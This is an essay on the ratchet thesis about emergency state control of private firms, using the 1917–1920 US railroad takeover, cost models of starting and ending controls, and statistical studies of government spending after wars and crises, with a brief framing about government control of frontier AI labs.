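# Emergency state control of private firms: when it lasts, when it is reversed, and what follows for AI labs

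## What the ratchet claim says and what counts as a reversal

Governments often take new powers over private firms during wars, depressions and other emergencies. According to the ratchet thesis, state power expands in a crisis and afterwards shrinks only part of the way back. The economic historian Robert Higgs developed the best-known version of the thesis in the 1980s, using American evidence. If he is right, a government that takes emergency control of a frontier AI lab, one of the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, will probably keep some of that control after the emergency ends.

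Both believers in the ratchet claim and doubters can cite the American railroads. In December 1917, during the First World War, President Woodrow Wilson took over the country's railroads and ran them through a federal Director General. Ownership stayed private throughout (Mark Joy, *On the Transportation Act of 1920*, 2021). The Transportation Act of 1920 ended federal control at 12:01 a.m. on March 1, 1920, after 26 months. The companies got their lines back but faced much heavier regulation. In *Dayton-Goose Creek Railway v. United States* (1924), Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the act put the railroads "more completely than ever" under the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal agency that regulated them. The Commission now supervised how they issued securities, shared out freight cars, built new lines and abandoned old ones.

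Doubters of the ratchet claim can point to the handover, while believers can point to the Commission. Both have the facts right, but they disagree about what counts as a reversal.

### Higgs's thesis

Higgs (1985), in *Crisis, Bigger Government, and Ideological Change*, divided each episode into five stages. In normal times, government grows steadily. When a crisis begins, it expands suddenly. It then stays at its height for a while, a stage Higgs called maturity. Retrenchment follows, and then normal growth resumes from a higher level than the old trend would have reached.

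Higgs treated most details of this picture as simplifications but insisted on four conditions. The initial jump and the retrenchment must both be large. When the retrenchment ends, government must still be above the level its pre-crisis growth would have produced by then. It must also stay above that growth path indefinitely, presumably until another crisis. Higgs called this last condition critical because without it the two paths could meet again, and the episode would count as a passing disturbance.

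Higgs expected retrenchment to end many emergency powers, although in popular versions of the thesis they often never end. The publisher's summary of *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987, reissued 2012), the book in which Higgs made the argument at length, describes the pattern as two steps forward and one step back. Repealing a control or returning a firm to its owners therefore does not refute Higgs.

Higgs argued that governments expand their powers in a crisis partly to hide costs, because an order to a factory or a draft notice does not appear in anyone's tax bill. In his view, they give up only some of these powers afterward, partly because agencies and their clients defend themselves, but more because people's beliefs have changed. Citizens who have lived under controls find that the predicted disasters did not come, and some have benefited from the new arrangements.

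A crisis alone is not enough, however. During the depression of 1893 to 1896, unemployment reached 18 percent by Higgs's figure, yet President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief and kept the gold standard, because his convictions ruled out the alternatives and the climate of opinion let him act on them. The thesis is therefore conditional, and it concerns the United States since the Progressive Era, the reform period of the early twentieth century. In *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect*, a post for the Independent Institute, Higgs objected to critics who wanted it to fit every country in every period. His objection is fair, but the more the thesis depends on American opinion in a particular era, the less it applies to a new kind of firm in a different one.

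Higgs also cared less about the size of government than about its scope, meaning the range of economic decisions over which officials have effective authority. Hiring more volunteer soldiers at market wages makes government bigger, whereas drafting them gives it a power over people's work that it did not previously use. Size and scope can change years apart. According to an encyclopedia entry on government growth at Econlib, an online economics library, the Social Security Act of 1935 widened the federal government's scope at once but did not much affect its spending for two decades. In the railroad case, size and scope moved in opposite directions, because the 1920 act that ended Washington's operation of the trains also gave the Commission more say over them.

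Higgs complained that economists kept reading and testing his thesis as a claim about government spending. The complaint is fair, but there is no ready measure of the scope of government power. The 1985 article assumed the ratchet pattern, based on the book, and listed archival questions that might explain it. So the part of the thesis that matters most to Higgs is also the hardest to check. A determined defender can nearly always find some trace of an old emergency in present law, so it helps to decide in advance what would count as a reversal.

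### Ownership, operating control and authority

A state can have three kinds of power over a firm. Ownership means it holds legal title. Operating control means it runs the firm while private owners keep the title. Authority to set rules means it can tell whoever runs the firm what the firm may charge, build, sell or close.

American courts had to distinguish these during and after the railroad takeover. A worker named Ault sued the Missouri Pacific Railroad over wages from the period of federal control. In *Missouri Pacific R. Co. v. Ault* (1921), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the company, though it still owned the railroad, was not liable because the government had been running it. In an earlier case, *Northern Pacific Railway Co. v. North Dakota*, the state argued that it could keep setting rates for traffic within its borders while the federal government ran the trains. The Supreme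 Court ruled for the federal government, which therefore held rate-setting authority as well as operating control.

The boats that the government acquired for inland waterways during the war are an odder case, because one arm of the state owned and ran them while another set their rules. In 1920 Congress transferred the boats to the Secretary of War, told him to keep the wartime shipping lines running, and made the service subject to the Interstate Commerce Act as if the boats were privately owned.

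The distinction matters because a government can give up one of these holdings and enlarge another on the same day, and because people who talk of "nationalizing" a firm often treat them as the same thing. A government may sell all its shares but keep every rule it wrote as owner. If it only ever had operating control, it has no shares to sell.

### Four tests of a reversal

A formal return is the legal end of a control, such as handing a firm back to its owners. The residue is the rules, agencies, obligations and precedents that remain afterwards. Because a formal return is easy to date, it is easy to overlook the residue. Four questions give a fuller account: who owns the firm, who makes the decisions, what residue remains, and how easily the state could impose the control again.

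On ownership the railroads had nothing to reverse. The question carries weight only where the state took title, as in an outright nationalization.

Whether managers regained control over decisions is harder to judge. After March 1920 they again ran the trains, but they needed a certificate from the Commission before they built or abandoned a line. Congress also required a railroad that earned more than 6 percent on the value of its property to put half the excess into a reserve and send the other half to the Commission, which lent it to other railroads. The statute took away much of managers' discretion on paper, but the Commission of the 1920s usually approved what they wanted to build or abandon. Reading the statute alone would therefore overstate the change, and the outcomes of disagreements between managers and regulators are better evidence.

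Some of the residue of the railroad takeover lasted much longer than the rest. Congress required the companies to keep paying at least the wages that wartime boards had set, but only until September 1, 1920. The wider system of regulation lasted about sixty years, until the Staggers Rail Act of 1980 largely deregulated the railroads, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, recounts in *Slow Train Coming?* The 1920 act also let the president, in war or when war threatened, have the Commission give priority to chosen traffic. The U.S. Code's section on war emergencies contains nearly the same provision today, now addressed to the Commission's successor. The verdict on the takeover therefore depends on when it is judged, because the residue looked permanent in 1925 but most of it had gone by 1985.

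Congress deliberately left the government able to take control again. The section of the 1920 act that ended federal control also preserved the president's wartime power to take over transportation systems. That power is still in the U.S. Code, whose title on the armed forces lets the president, in time of war, take possession of all or part of any transportation system. The provision's source note traces it to August 1916. The government also took control of railroads outside a world war. An order in the Truman Library, *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads* (1948), placed a list of railroads under the Secretary of the Army from noon on May 10, 1948.

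Still, Congress passed the 1916 provision sixteen months before Wilson used it. Its survival put the railroads back where they had stood before the takeover, so it cannot fairly count as an effect of the takeover. The takeover did give officials experience running a national railroad system, and they now knew roughly how to do it.

### The baseline problem

More generally, it is hard to show that a crisis left government larger, because we need to know how large government would have been without the crisis, and government was usually growing already.

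Suppose an index of government size stands at 100 when a crisis begins and had been growing by 3 percent a year. The crisis drives it up to 200, and ten years after the start it has fallen to 150. Government is now 50 percent larger than before the crisis, but ten years of 3 percent growth would have taken the index to about 134 without the crisis. The crisis can therefore account for only the remaining 16 points, which put the index 12 percent above trend. If the index had fallen back to 134, there would be no ratchet, even though government would be a third larger than before the crisis.

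The result depends heavily on the assumed growth rate, and nobody can observe how government would have grown without the crisis.

| Yearly growth assumed without the crisis | Expected level after ten years | How far an actual level of 150 lies above it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 122 | 23 percent |
| 3 percent | 134 | 12 percent |
| 4 percent | 148 | 1 percent |

Lowering the assumed trend growth rate by one percentage point nearly doubles the ratchet, and raising it by one point nearly eliminates it. The result also depends on growth after year ten. If government keeps growing at 3 percent, the 12 percent gap never closes. If its growth slows to 2 percent while the trend continues at 3, the trend catches up about eleven years later, and the episode counts as temporary under Higgs's fourth condition.

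Higgs saw the problem, so the thesis compares government with its projected trend rather than its old level. But Higgs also suggested that the trend might have faded without crises to sustain it. Some scholars argue, for example, that high wartime taxes accustomed citizens to the levies that later paid for the welfare state. If crises did sustain the trend, the baseline without them is lower and the ratchet looks bigger. The ratchet looks smaller if, as the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule (2003) argue in *Accommodating Emergencies*, executive power rose mainly because of long-term technological and demographic change that would have continued with or without emergencies. They were writing about constitutional powers after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

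In a later reply to a critic, Posner and Vermeule add that people may have supported stricter security after 2001 simply because the attacks showed them that good security could save far more lives than they had thought. This complicates the baseline further. If a control lasts because the crisis revealed a danger that already existed, a better-informed government would have adopted it earlier, and its persistence is poor evidence that emergencies distort policy. Even so, firms remain subject to the control after the crisis ends.

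For the railroads, we have only a legislative history and no index to project. Congress had regulated them since 1887. Michael Martorelli (2024) notes in *Financial History* magazine that a congressional committee had begun to investigate their problems in 1916. Congress passed a law on the supply and exchange of freight cars in May 1917, seven months before the takeover, though by then the country was at war. Congress would probably have passed some of the 1920 act without the takeover. But reformers had urged many of the act's features for years without success until federal operation forced Congress to decide what should follow it. The takeover seems to have hastened, and perhaps enlarged, a change that was already under way.

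### Evidence that bears on the question

Spending statistics cover many countries and long periods and allow at least an estimate of the baseline, but they are nearly useless for detecting a new power that costs the treasury little. Emergency statutes give exact dates for a formal return and show the default rule, which is whether a control ends unless someone renews it or continues unless someone ends it. Finding out who actually decided requires histories of particular firms, which are few and overrepresent dramatic seizures.

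Privatizations and renationalizations are more numerous, and they have moved ownership in both directions. Many were not prompted by an emergency, so they are better evidence about whether a government can undo its control over a firm than about whether crises make that control last. Official secrecy needs separate treatment because it restricts what people may know and publish, and those restrictions can all remain in force after a firm changes owners.

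## Theories of why state control persists or ends

A government can have good reason to keep a control that it would not introduce today, because introducing and removing a control both take resources. A small model shows how large this effect is. It also helps compare theories of why controls last or end, since most of them amount to a claim about one of the model's four quantities.

### The cost of starting and the cost of ending

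Starting a control has a cost, S, which covers passing the law, overcoming opposition and putting officials in place. Ending it has a cost, E, which might include severance pay, a fight in the legislature and rebuilding private management. Decision-makers judge the control's net yearly benefit to be n, which can be negative, and they look T years ahead. They start the control if nT exceeds S. They end an existing one only if nT falls below minus E, because only then would keeping it cost them more than ending it.

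With S = 10, E = 20 and T = 10, a government starts a control when n is above 1, ends one when n is below −2, and otherwise leaves things as they are. Suppose n is −1 today in two countries, but rose to 4 in one of them during a past war. That country took control of its firms and still has it, because ten more years of control would cost 10 and ending it would cost 20. The other country never took control. Their present circumstances are identical, so only their histories explain why one controls its firms and the other does not.

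The width of this range is (S + E)/T, which is 3 here. The range is much wider when the horizon is short. A politician who looks only two years ahead, to the next election, starts a control when n is above 5 and ends one when n is below −10.

The model has no bias toward control, though. If a bad spell pushes n below −2, the government drops the control and does not restore it when n later recovers to 0. The model produces a ratchet only if we also assume that crises push n up more often than down, or that something raises n or E once a control exists.

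### Why controls last

Higgs explained changed beliefs by comparing ideology with technology, because people get better at whatever they are already doing. Officials who run a command system develop better information systems, allocation rules and ways of settling disputes between bureaus, and the controls become less irritating to the people under them. Meanwhile, hardly anyone is learning how to make the market alternative work better.

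Higgs offered the gold standard as a case for historians to test. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917 gave the president power over gold and foreign exchange. In March 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt used it as the legal basis for closing the banks, the first step in taking the country off gold. Higgs suspected that politicians who remembered the wartime restrictions found this easier to accept. In the post for the Independent Institute he also pointed to a closely connected generation of officials who shaped American foreign and defense policy for decades after the Second World War.

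On this account, controls that work tolerably well should last. Badly run controls should be less likely to last, and Higgs conceded that opponents could make good use of their failures. He presumed that the lessons in favor of control would outweigh those against it, but he left the question to historical research.

*The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) describes a mechanism that does not depend on beliefs, in which ending a government scheme hurts people who never profited from it. Suppose a city limits taxi licenses, so that each brings its holder $10,000 a year on top of normal earnings. If investors expect a return of 5 percent, a license will sell for about $200,000. The first holder sells it and keeps the gain. The buyer earns 5 percent on the purchase price, no better than elsewhere, but loses the whole amount if the city lifts the limit. New York's licenses reached $1.2 million,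 according to The Troy Messenger's *The unintended consequences of Uber*.

Phasing the scheme out is also awkward. In *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, Kay (2004) asked who would buy an asset that is certain to lose value. Dublin softened the problem by giving new licenses to established operators, who could sell them to newcomers. Tullock regarded such traps as mistakes, but in *Transitional gains and rent extraction*, Holcombe (2019) suggested that politicians may set them on purpose, since people with a valuable privilege will pay to keep it.

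But if the limit wastes money, passengers would gain more from its removal than the owners would lose, so passengers could in principle buy the owners out and still benefit. They are too scattered to organize this, but a government could fund the buyout from taxes, so the trap makes E large but not infinite. Outsiders can also get around the trap, as ridesharing companies did when they drove fares down while cities still limited licenses. For firms under emergency control, the trap should matter most where the control creates something people can buy, such as a protected contract or an exclusive route. A brief takeover that creates no such asset should be easier to undo.

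Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that a policy can survive even when most voters would gain from ending it, and even when voters are rational and do not mind risk. Their argument does not depend on sunk costs. Their example was trade reform. Suppose 60 of 100 voters work in a protected industry and 40 in another. Lifting the protection would cost 40 of the 60 workers 0.2 each. The other 20 would change industries and gain 0.2 each, as would the 40 voters already outside. So 60 people would gain, 40 would lose, and total income would rise by 4. But none of the 60 workers knows in advance who the 20 gainers will be. Each faces an expected loss of about 0.067, so all 60 vote against the reform and it fails.

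Uncertainty can also lead voters to pass a reform that hurts most of them. Suppose 90 of the 100 voters start in the protected industry. Under the reform, 70 of them would lose 0.067 each, while the other 20 and the 10 voters outside the industry would gain 0.3 each. Because the 90 don't know which group they will be in, each expects to gain about 0.015 and votes yes. Once the 70 discover that they have lost, they can vote to repeal the reform. If voters reject a reform, however, they never learn who would have gained from it, so they keep rejecting it.

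Emergency control is an unusual case for this argument because governments seldom put it to a vote first. Fernandez and Rodrik noted that authoritarian governments in Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey imposed trade reforms against the wishes of business, which later became the reforms' strongest defender. Control imposed in a crisis may gain support in the same way, as the winners find out who they are and other people move into the jobs it favors. Still, voters who lived under private management two years ago remember how they fared, so returning to it involves little uncertainty. After twenty years few of them could say how they had fared, so the bias against ending control should be much stronger.

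Pierson (2000) gives time an even larger role in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, arguing that a path becomes harder to leave the longer people follow it. He took from the economist Brian Arthur four conditions that cause this: high set-up costs, learning through use, benefits from doing what others do, and expectations that help to fulfill themselves. He illustrated the process with an urn holding one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw shifts the odds from even to two to one, but the thousandth hardly changes them, so the mix settles early, though it could settle at almost any ratio.

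State control of a firm could also become harder to end over time, as suppliers redesign their products for the new buyer, staff learn its procedures, and other agencies write rules that presuppose it. Suppose the cost of ending control, E, starts at 5 and rises by 3 each year. At first, a government with a ten-year horizon would give up control once n, the yearly net benefit of keeping it, fell below −0.5. After five years, E would be 20, and n would have to fall below −2.

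Pierson thought politics was especially prone to path dependence. Politicians face the drawbacks of switching immediately, while the benefits usually come after they leave office. Legislators who expect to lose power may also make their agencies hard for successors to change. Pierson accepted that governments can sometimes order everyone to switch together, as Britain did with the metric system, but he considered that an easy case because switching costs were low. Critics of path dependence reply that far-sighted investors will pay for a better path, and Pierson answered that politics has few such investors. A seized firm may be an exception, since its owners stand to gain for years from getting it back.

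Agencies have their own reasons to keep a control going, and they can do so by finding new work when the old work runs out and by cultivating clients who will defend them. In late 1973, the US government set up what became the Federal Energy Administration to deal with the Arab oil embargo. According to Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976), the agency outlived the embargo by taking up the cause of energy independence, which had no obvious end date. *Policy networks and the US congressional efforts to terminate four…* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes partly to its network of supporters. The Interstate Commerce Commission, the Civil Aeronautics Board and the Office of Technology Assessment did not. However, four cases are few,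 and it is easy to find strong supporters around an agency once one knows that it survived.

US federal agencies end more often than their reputation suggests. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, counted 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251, or 59 percent, had ended by 1997. (The article prints 62 percent, which does not match its counts.) An earlier study by Herbert Kaufman found that only 27 of 421 agencies had ended, but it left out every agency that was both created and abolished between 1923 and 1973.

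Lewis defines agency death broadly, counting agencies that lost their name, place and some of their functions while their staff carried on. Even so, the finding makes it hard to attribute the ratchet mainly to agencies' efforts to survive. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to take over the remaining work. Lewis thought an agency's authority usually outlives it in this way, which a theory of bureaucratic survival cannot explain.

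### The default rule

Without a sunset clause, state control continues until someone ends it. A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it, so supporters of the control have to win a vote to keep it, while opponents only have to block renewal.

In the model, suppose that one renewal costs R and covers the whole ten years, and that letting the control lapse costs nothing. The government then renews only if nT exceeds R. With R = 5, an existing control survives only when n is above 0.5, rather than at values down to −2. The range of n in which the outcome depends on whether the control already exists shrinks from 3 to 0.5, and it disappears if renewing the control costs as much as starting it.

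With an expiry date, opponents don't have to pass a repeal, but ending control still means paying the staff's severance and rebuilding a management team. Suppose that these practical costs, K, make up 12 of the original 20. The government then renews control if nT − R > −K, or equivalently if n > (R − K)/T. Renewal may also become routine, which makes R small.

| Default rule | Control ends when n is below | Range in which history decides |
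|---|---|---|
| Continues unless repealed | −2 | −2 to 1 |
| Lapses unless renewed at a cost of 5; lapse is free | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Lapses unless renewed at a cost of 5; lapse costs 12 | −0.7 | −0.7 to 1 |
| Lapses unless renewed at a cost of 1; lapse costs 12 | −1.1 | −1.1 to 1 |

In the country that fought the war, where n is −1, state control would end under either rule with a contested renewal and continue under the rule with a routine one. An expiry date should therefore have the most effect where the obstacles to ending a control are political and the renewal vote is truly contested, and the least effect on a firm that has thoroughly adapted to state operation.

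A sunset clause may also make controls easier to start, because legislators who would refuse a permanent power may accept a temporary one. If the clause cuts S from 10 to 6, a government will impose the control at any n above 0.6. Takeovers would then be more common and probably shorter.

### Owners, money and courts

The effect of a duty to compensate owners depends on when the government pays. If it buys the firm outright, the payment is part of S. This may deter the takeover, but once the government has paid, it can recover the money only if it finds a buyer for the firm. If it instead pays the owners each year for the use of their property, the payment reduces n and stops when control ends. In the example above, a yearly payment of 2 would lower n from −1 to −3, and the government would hand the firm back.

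Compensation can also hinder a firm's release from state control. Kaplow (2003) observed in *Transition Policy* that virtually all reform creates gains and losses for people who acted under the old rules. Suppliers who built plants for a state-run firm may lose money when state control ends, and if they too can demand payment, E rises.

Whether the original company still exists may matter as much as any payment. Under operating control the company survives, so the government knows whom to return the firm to and can do so by setting a date. If the government has dissolved the company and merged its operations into a ministry, someone must first decide what to sell, to whom and at what price.

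Owners who still hold their stake also press the state to give up control. They are few compared with taxpayers or customers, they know what they would gain, and they often have an association or a board that can lobby for them. Agencies and their clients have the same advantage when they press to keep control. Owners whom the state has bought out have less reason to organize, because they have taken the money and invested it elsewhere.

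Owners' moral claim to regain control can fade even when their financial interest in it does not. *Pulling the Rug Out From Under People Is Unfair* (Dorf on Law, 2015) illustrates this with rent control. After decades of sales, the current landlords have bought their buildings cheaply because of the controls, so repeal would give them a windfall and do nothing for the landlords who originally lost. Investors who buy a seized firm's shares at a discount are in the same position, but they will still lobby for the firm's return.

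Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argued in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that budget deficits can discourage a government from closing an agency, although deficits seem an obvious reason to give up a control. Closing an agency costs money at once, because staff need severance pay or relocation, legislators want other spending in return for their votes, and another office has to take over any duties that the law still requires. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary told Congress in 1996 that dismantling her department would raise costs in the short term and save little later. She had an interest in keeping the department, but Carpenter and Lewis also found, in statistics on federal agencies, that the government was less likely to abolish them when deficits were high or when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency.

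Unlike an agency, a firm can be sold. The proceeds reduce E and may even turn it into a gain, so a deficit that helps an agency survive might hasten the sale of a state company. When the state operates a firm without owning it, fiscal pressure works only through n, by making a badly run firm's yearly losses harder to bear.

Courts can end a control without a legislative majority. An owner needs only standing to sue and a defect in the government's legal authority, and a judge who finds the defect need not ask whether ending the control is worth the disruption. Courts should therefore be most likely to end controls that an executive imposed without clear statutory backing. Owners have a much weaker case where the legislature plainly authorized the takeover. The legislature can also repair a defect by passing a new law, but it would then incur something like S again, and after the emergency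 it may not want to.

Changes in governing ideas can weaken support for state control as well as strengthen it. Lewis found that agencies were at greater risk once their political opponents gained power. A new government with different convictions puts a lower value on n for many controls at once, whether or not the emergencies that produced them have ended. If ideas are the main force, controls of different ages and origins should therefore end together, whereas each should end soon after its own crisis if the end of the emergency matters most.

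### Where the theories conflict

The theories differ most clearly on how an agency's age affects its survival. The economist Anthony Downs held that an agency is most vulnerable when it is new and becomes safer as it gains allies. Pierson's argument also implies that state control is easiest to end early. But if legislators design agencies to resist their opponents, a new agency should be very safe because the coalition that built it is still in power, and it should become more vulnerable as that coalition breaks up.

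Carpenter and Lewis expected an agency's risk of abolition to rise and then fall. In their model, politicians do not know at first whether an agency works well, and they learn from rare, conspicuous failures. Since abolition is hard to reverse, they wait for more evidence before acting. Over agencies' first fifty years, the risk peaked at five years. This is decent evidence against Downs, although an agency created by statute in peacetime is a poor proxy for a private firm that the state seized in a war.

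Other conflicts are over whether a given factor prolongs state control or helps end it. For Higgs, experience of control raises n, but for Carpenter and Lewis, experience leads politicians to abolish agencies. Tullock's buyers and a seized firm's shareholders are both identifiable groups with a great deal at stake, but the buyers resist the end of control and the shareholders demand it. A large compensation bill may prevent a takeover, or it may buy off the people who would have fought to reverse it.

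The model does not settle these questions, because its results depend on the numbers one puts in. Nobody can read E from a budget, and n depends on whose losses the government chooses to count. A control that has lasted twenty years may have lasted because officials still find it useful, or because they want to end it but are unwilling to accept the consequences of ending it. The theories cannot be used to distinguish these cases without evidence of what the officials wanted and what stopped them.

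## Statistical studies of government size after wars and crises

Most statistical tests of the ratchet measure government size by public spending. They have found lasting increases after the largest wars, but much less consistently after economic crises.

### Britain and the displacement effect

In *The Growth in Government Expenditure and National Income* (1961), Peacock and Wiseman compared British government spending with national product from 1890 to 1955. Spending rose sharply in each world war, then fell, but settled at a higher level than before the war. They called this kind of lasting increase after a war or other upheaval the displacement effect. According to Pearson's *Public spending and receipts*, they attributed it partly to taxpayers having grown used to high wartime taxes.

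A simpler explanation is that governments keep paying for wars after they end. After the First World War, interest on the national debt took almost 30 percent of British government spending for a time. In *War-Related and Defense Expenditures*, another chapter of the same book, Peacock and Wiseman therefore subtracted debt interest, war pensions and compensation for war damage, and then defense as well. The remaining spending still rose to a higher level at each war. The shares below are calculated from the amounts they printed.

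| Year | All government spending, percent of national product | Without defense and war-related costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1890 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| 1910 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| 1920 | 26.2 | 10.6 |
| 1928 | 24.2 | 13.4 |
| 1938 | 30.0 | 16.4 |
| 1950 | 39.0 | 25.8 |
| 1955 | 36.6 | 22.1 |

The First World War looks less important in the right-hand column. Total spending doubled as a share of national product between 1910 and 1920, but civil spending rose by only 2.3 percentage points, less than half its rise between 1920 and 1938. The increase at the Second World War is much clearer. Peacock and Wiseman warned that subtracting all defense spending removes too much, because a government that had bought fewer weapons would probably have spent some of the money on other things.

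After Britain's wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France, by contrast, government spending eventually returned to its prewar share of national product. It was 11 percent in 1792, 29 percent in 1814 and 11 percent again by 1841. Peacock and Wiseman attributed the return to general hostility to public spending and to governments that knew a war could raise spending permanently and worked to prevent it. Higgs also thought that ideas determine how far government shrinks afterwards. Peacock and Wiseman believed that civil spending had still risen during the wars, but that the fall in total spending hid the increase.

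### Lasting shifts and temporary spikes

Suppose spending is 20 percent of national income in each of the ten years before a war and 25 percent in each of the ten years after it. If we exclude the war years and fit a single average of 22.5 percent to the other twenty, each year differs from it by 2.5 points, and the squared differences add up to 125. If we fit a separate average to each side of the war, that sum falls to zero. If spending had instead returned to 20 percent after the war, the second average would not have improved the fit, however high spending rose during the war.

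A structural-break test makes the same comparison with real, noisy figures, usually with a trend in place of the average. The researcher accepts a break only if allowing for it improves the fit by more than chance would. If the date is not fixed in advance, the researcher tests every year and requires a larger improvement, because one year out of many will always look best.

Slow fading is harder to detect. If a tenth of the extra spending disappears each year, about 35 percent of it remains after ten years and 12 percent after twenty. With only ten years of peacetime data, a researcher could easily mistake slow fading for a permanent shift.

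*War Making and State Making* (Rasler and Thompson, 1985) used a related method, the Box-Tiao intervention model, in which the researcher supplies the dates of the wars and estimates how much each one changed a series and whether the change lasted. The study covered spending and taxes in Britain (1700–1980), the United States (1792–1980), France (1815–1979) and Japan (1878–1980). Global wars, the longest and widest conflicts, tended to raise both abruptly and permanently, whereas most other wars between states had only temporary effects. The lasting increases included spending unrelated to war, and some came before 1900. This is the best statistical support for the ratchet, though Rasler and Thompson noted exceptions. There have been few global wars, and the same ones involved several of these countries at once, so the four countries provide much less evidence than four independent tests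 would.

Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, looked for breaks in the British spending share from 1836 onwards. They found four, two of which coincided with major social upheavals. The displacement effect does not explain the other two.

Holcombe (1993) examined US federal spending since 1800 in *Are There Ratchets in the Growth of Federal Government Spending?* and saw apparent ratchets at the Civil War, both world wars and the Great Depression. After he allowed for war-related spending and for serial correlation, the tendency of one year's figure to resemble the last, only the First World War and the Depression still stood out clearly. Both fell close to a large rise in the trend growth rate early in the twentieth century. Holcombe concluded that the real puzzle was why government grew so much faster in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth.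 Tullock, in *Government Spending*, similarly objected that crises cannot explain why American government spending stayed roughly level from 1790 to 1929, a period that included the Civil War and the First World War.

Goff (1998), in *Persistence in Government Spending Fluctuations*, defended Peacock and Wiseman. He fitted models in which each year's spending depends on spending and unexpected shocks in earlier years, then traced the effect of a single shock. He also compared how much spending varies over long and short intervals. Changes over ten years vary little more than changes over one year if shocks fade, but the variation keeps accumulating if shocks last. Both methods showed strong persistence, which increased during the twentieth century. Persistence alone does not establish a ratchet, because in a standard model of this kind a sudden cut lasts as long as a sudden increase. A ratchet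 also requires crises to push spending up more often than down.

### How the choice of dates changes the answer

The size of the ratchet that a study finds depends on when the study ends. A study of Britain that starts in 1792 finds a large ratchet if it ends in 1822, when government spending was still 19 percent of national product. It finds no ratchet if it ends in 1841, and if it ends in 1890 it finds that spending fell to 9 percent. The start date matters too. Spending as a share of national product rose by about 11 percentage points between 1933 and 1955, but by less than 7 between 1938 and 1955, because rearmament had already raised it by 1938.

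Choosing a trend is no easier. British civil spending rose from 4.9 to 8.3 percent of national product between 1890 and 1910, before either world war. Growth at the same percentage rate would have brought it to about 27 percent by 1955, when it was actually 22 percent. Adding the same number of percentage points each year would have brought it to only 16 percent. Whether the two world wars left civil spending above or below its trend therefore depends on which projection one uses. The period from 1890 to 1910 also included the South African War of 1899 to 1902, which Peacock and Wiseman thought had itself caused some displacement.

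Economists had a similar dispute about Sweden. Tyler Cowen had argued that most government growth would have happened without war, citing Sweden, which stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the largest governments in the developed world. Bryan Caplan replied on Econlib (2014) that the wars had still affected Sweden considerably, since government's share of its national product rose by 25 percentage points during the second, compared with 35 in the United States. Cowen answered in the comments that the spike had not moved Sweden off its long-run trend. Caplan thought the trend had steepened in the 1930s and that spending had fallen only partway back after 1945. One reader pointed out that nobody could say where the steeper trend line should begin. Higgs complained that the discussion had little to do with his argument.

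Caplan's figures undermine Sweden as an example of a country without a crisis. But they do not establish a ratchet there, because whether there was one depends on where one draws the line.

### Economic crises in many countries

Bjørnskov and Rode (2019), in *Crisis, Ideology, and Interventionist Policy Ratchets*, studied economic crises in 69 countries from 1975 to 2015. Crises of economic growth increased the size of government and the amount of regulation more under left-wing governments than under others. There was also "some evidence" of ratchets, meaning that certain crisis policies tended to stay whichever party governed next. According to a fuller summary of an earlier version, *And Yet It Grows* (2017), the extra spending was mainly on government consumption, transfers and subsidies, and governments seemed able to cut back only during long periods of growth.

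The claim about ratchets was stronger in 2016, when Bjørnskov and Rode reported "clear evidence" of them in every policy area, using data for 68 countries up to 2010. But those data ended two years after the 2008 financial crisis, too early to tell whether its policies would last. A lack of evidence that right-wing governments reversed an increase also does not prove that the increase was permanent. The effect of ideology may depend on the crisis, too. According to The Loop's *Left-wing austerity during international crises*, left-wing governments followed tighter fiscal policies than right-wing ones in the last two international crises.

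Results also changed between versions of another study, which covered 70 countries from 1966 to 2010 and measured changes over five and ten years. In *Crises and Government*, Bologna and Young (2014) reported that banking crises were associated with smaller government and foreign debt crises with larger government. In the journal article, Young and Bologna (2016) reported that most effects were statistically insignificant, although inflation and currency crises reduced regulation over ten years. A 2018 book chapter, also titled *Crises and government*, reports that government was larger five years after a currency crisis and larger still after ten.

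The last two results could both be true, since a government can spend more while regulating less. But the main finding changed from version to version, so it is hard to rely much on any one result. Ten years of continuous government growth also does not fit Higgs's sequence, which includes a large retrenchment.

Tejera, Veron and Futerman (2020), in *The "Ratchet Effect" in the Growth of Government*, studied ordinary booms and recessions. They used a model by the economists Hercowitz and Strawczynski that lets government spending as a share of GDP respond differently in years of fast and slow growth. If the share rises in bad years and falls by less in good ones, it grows over time. Hercowitz and Strawczynski had estimated that this added about 2 percent of GDP to government spending in rich OECD countries between 1974 and 1998, a modest amount for 24 years.

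Tejera and colleagues found no such pattern in Argentina from 1961 to 2009. The spending share was 31 percent in 1981, 22 percent in 1991, 31 percent in 2001 and 25 percent in 2002, during a deep recession. Their estimates weakly suggest that the share tended to fall in bad years. A likely reason is that a government that cannot borrow in a slump has to cut spending, so a crisis may ratchet spending up only if the government can still borrow.

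### Crises that bring liberalization

Some economists expect crises to reduce state control. In *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, Fidrmuc and Mayes explain the best-known argument, by Alberto Alesina and Allan Drazen. Everyone may agree that a policy is unsustainable, but each group delays reform in the hope that another will bear the burden. The groups can keep waiting through a mild crisis, but a severe one makes waiting so harmful that one of them gives in.

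Some earlier studies support this. Hans Pitlik and Steffen Wirth, for instance, found that deep crises led to liberalization and moderate ones had little effect. Fidrmuc and Mayes looked at five-year changes in an index of economic freedom, mostly in rich countries and eastern Europe after 1990, and found little evidence that crises generally lead to liberalization. Right-wing governments tended to liberalize after high inflation, but not after economic contractions.

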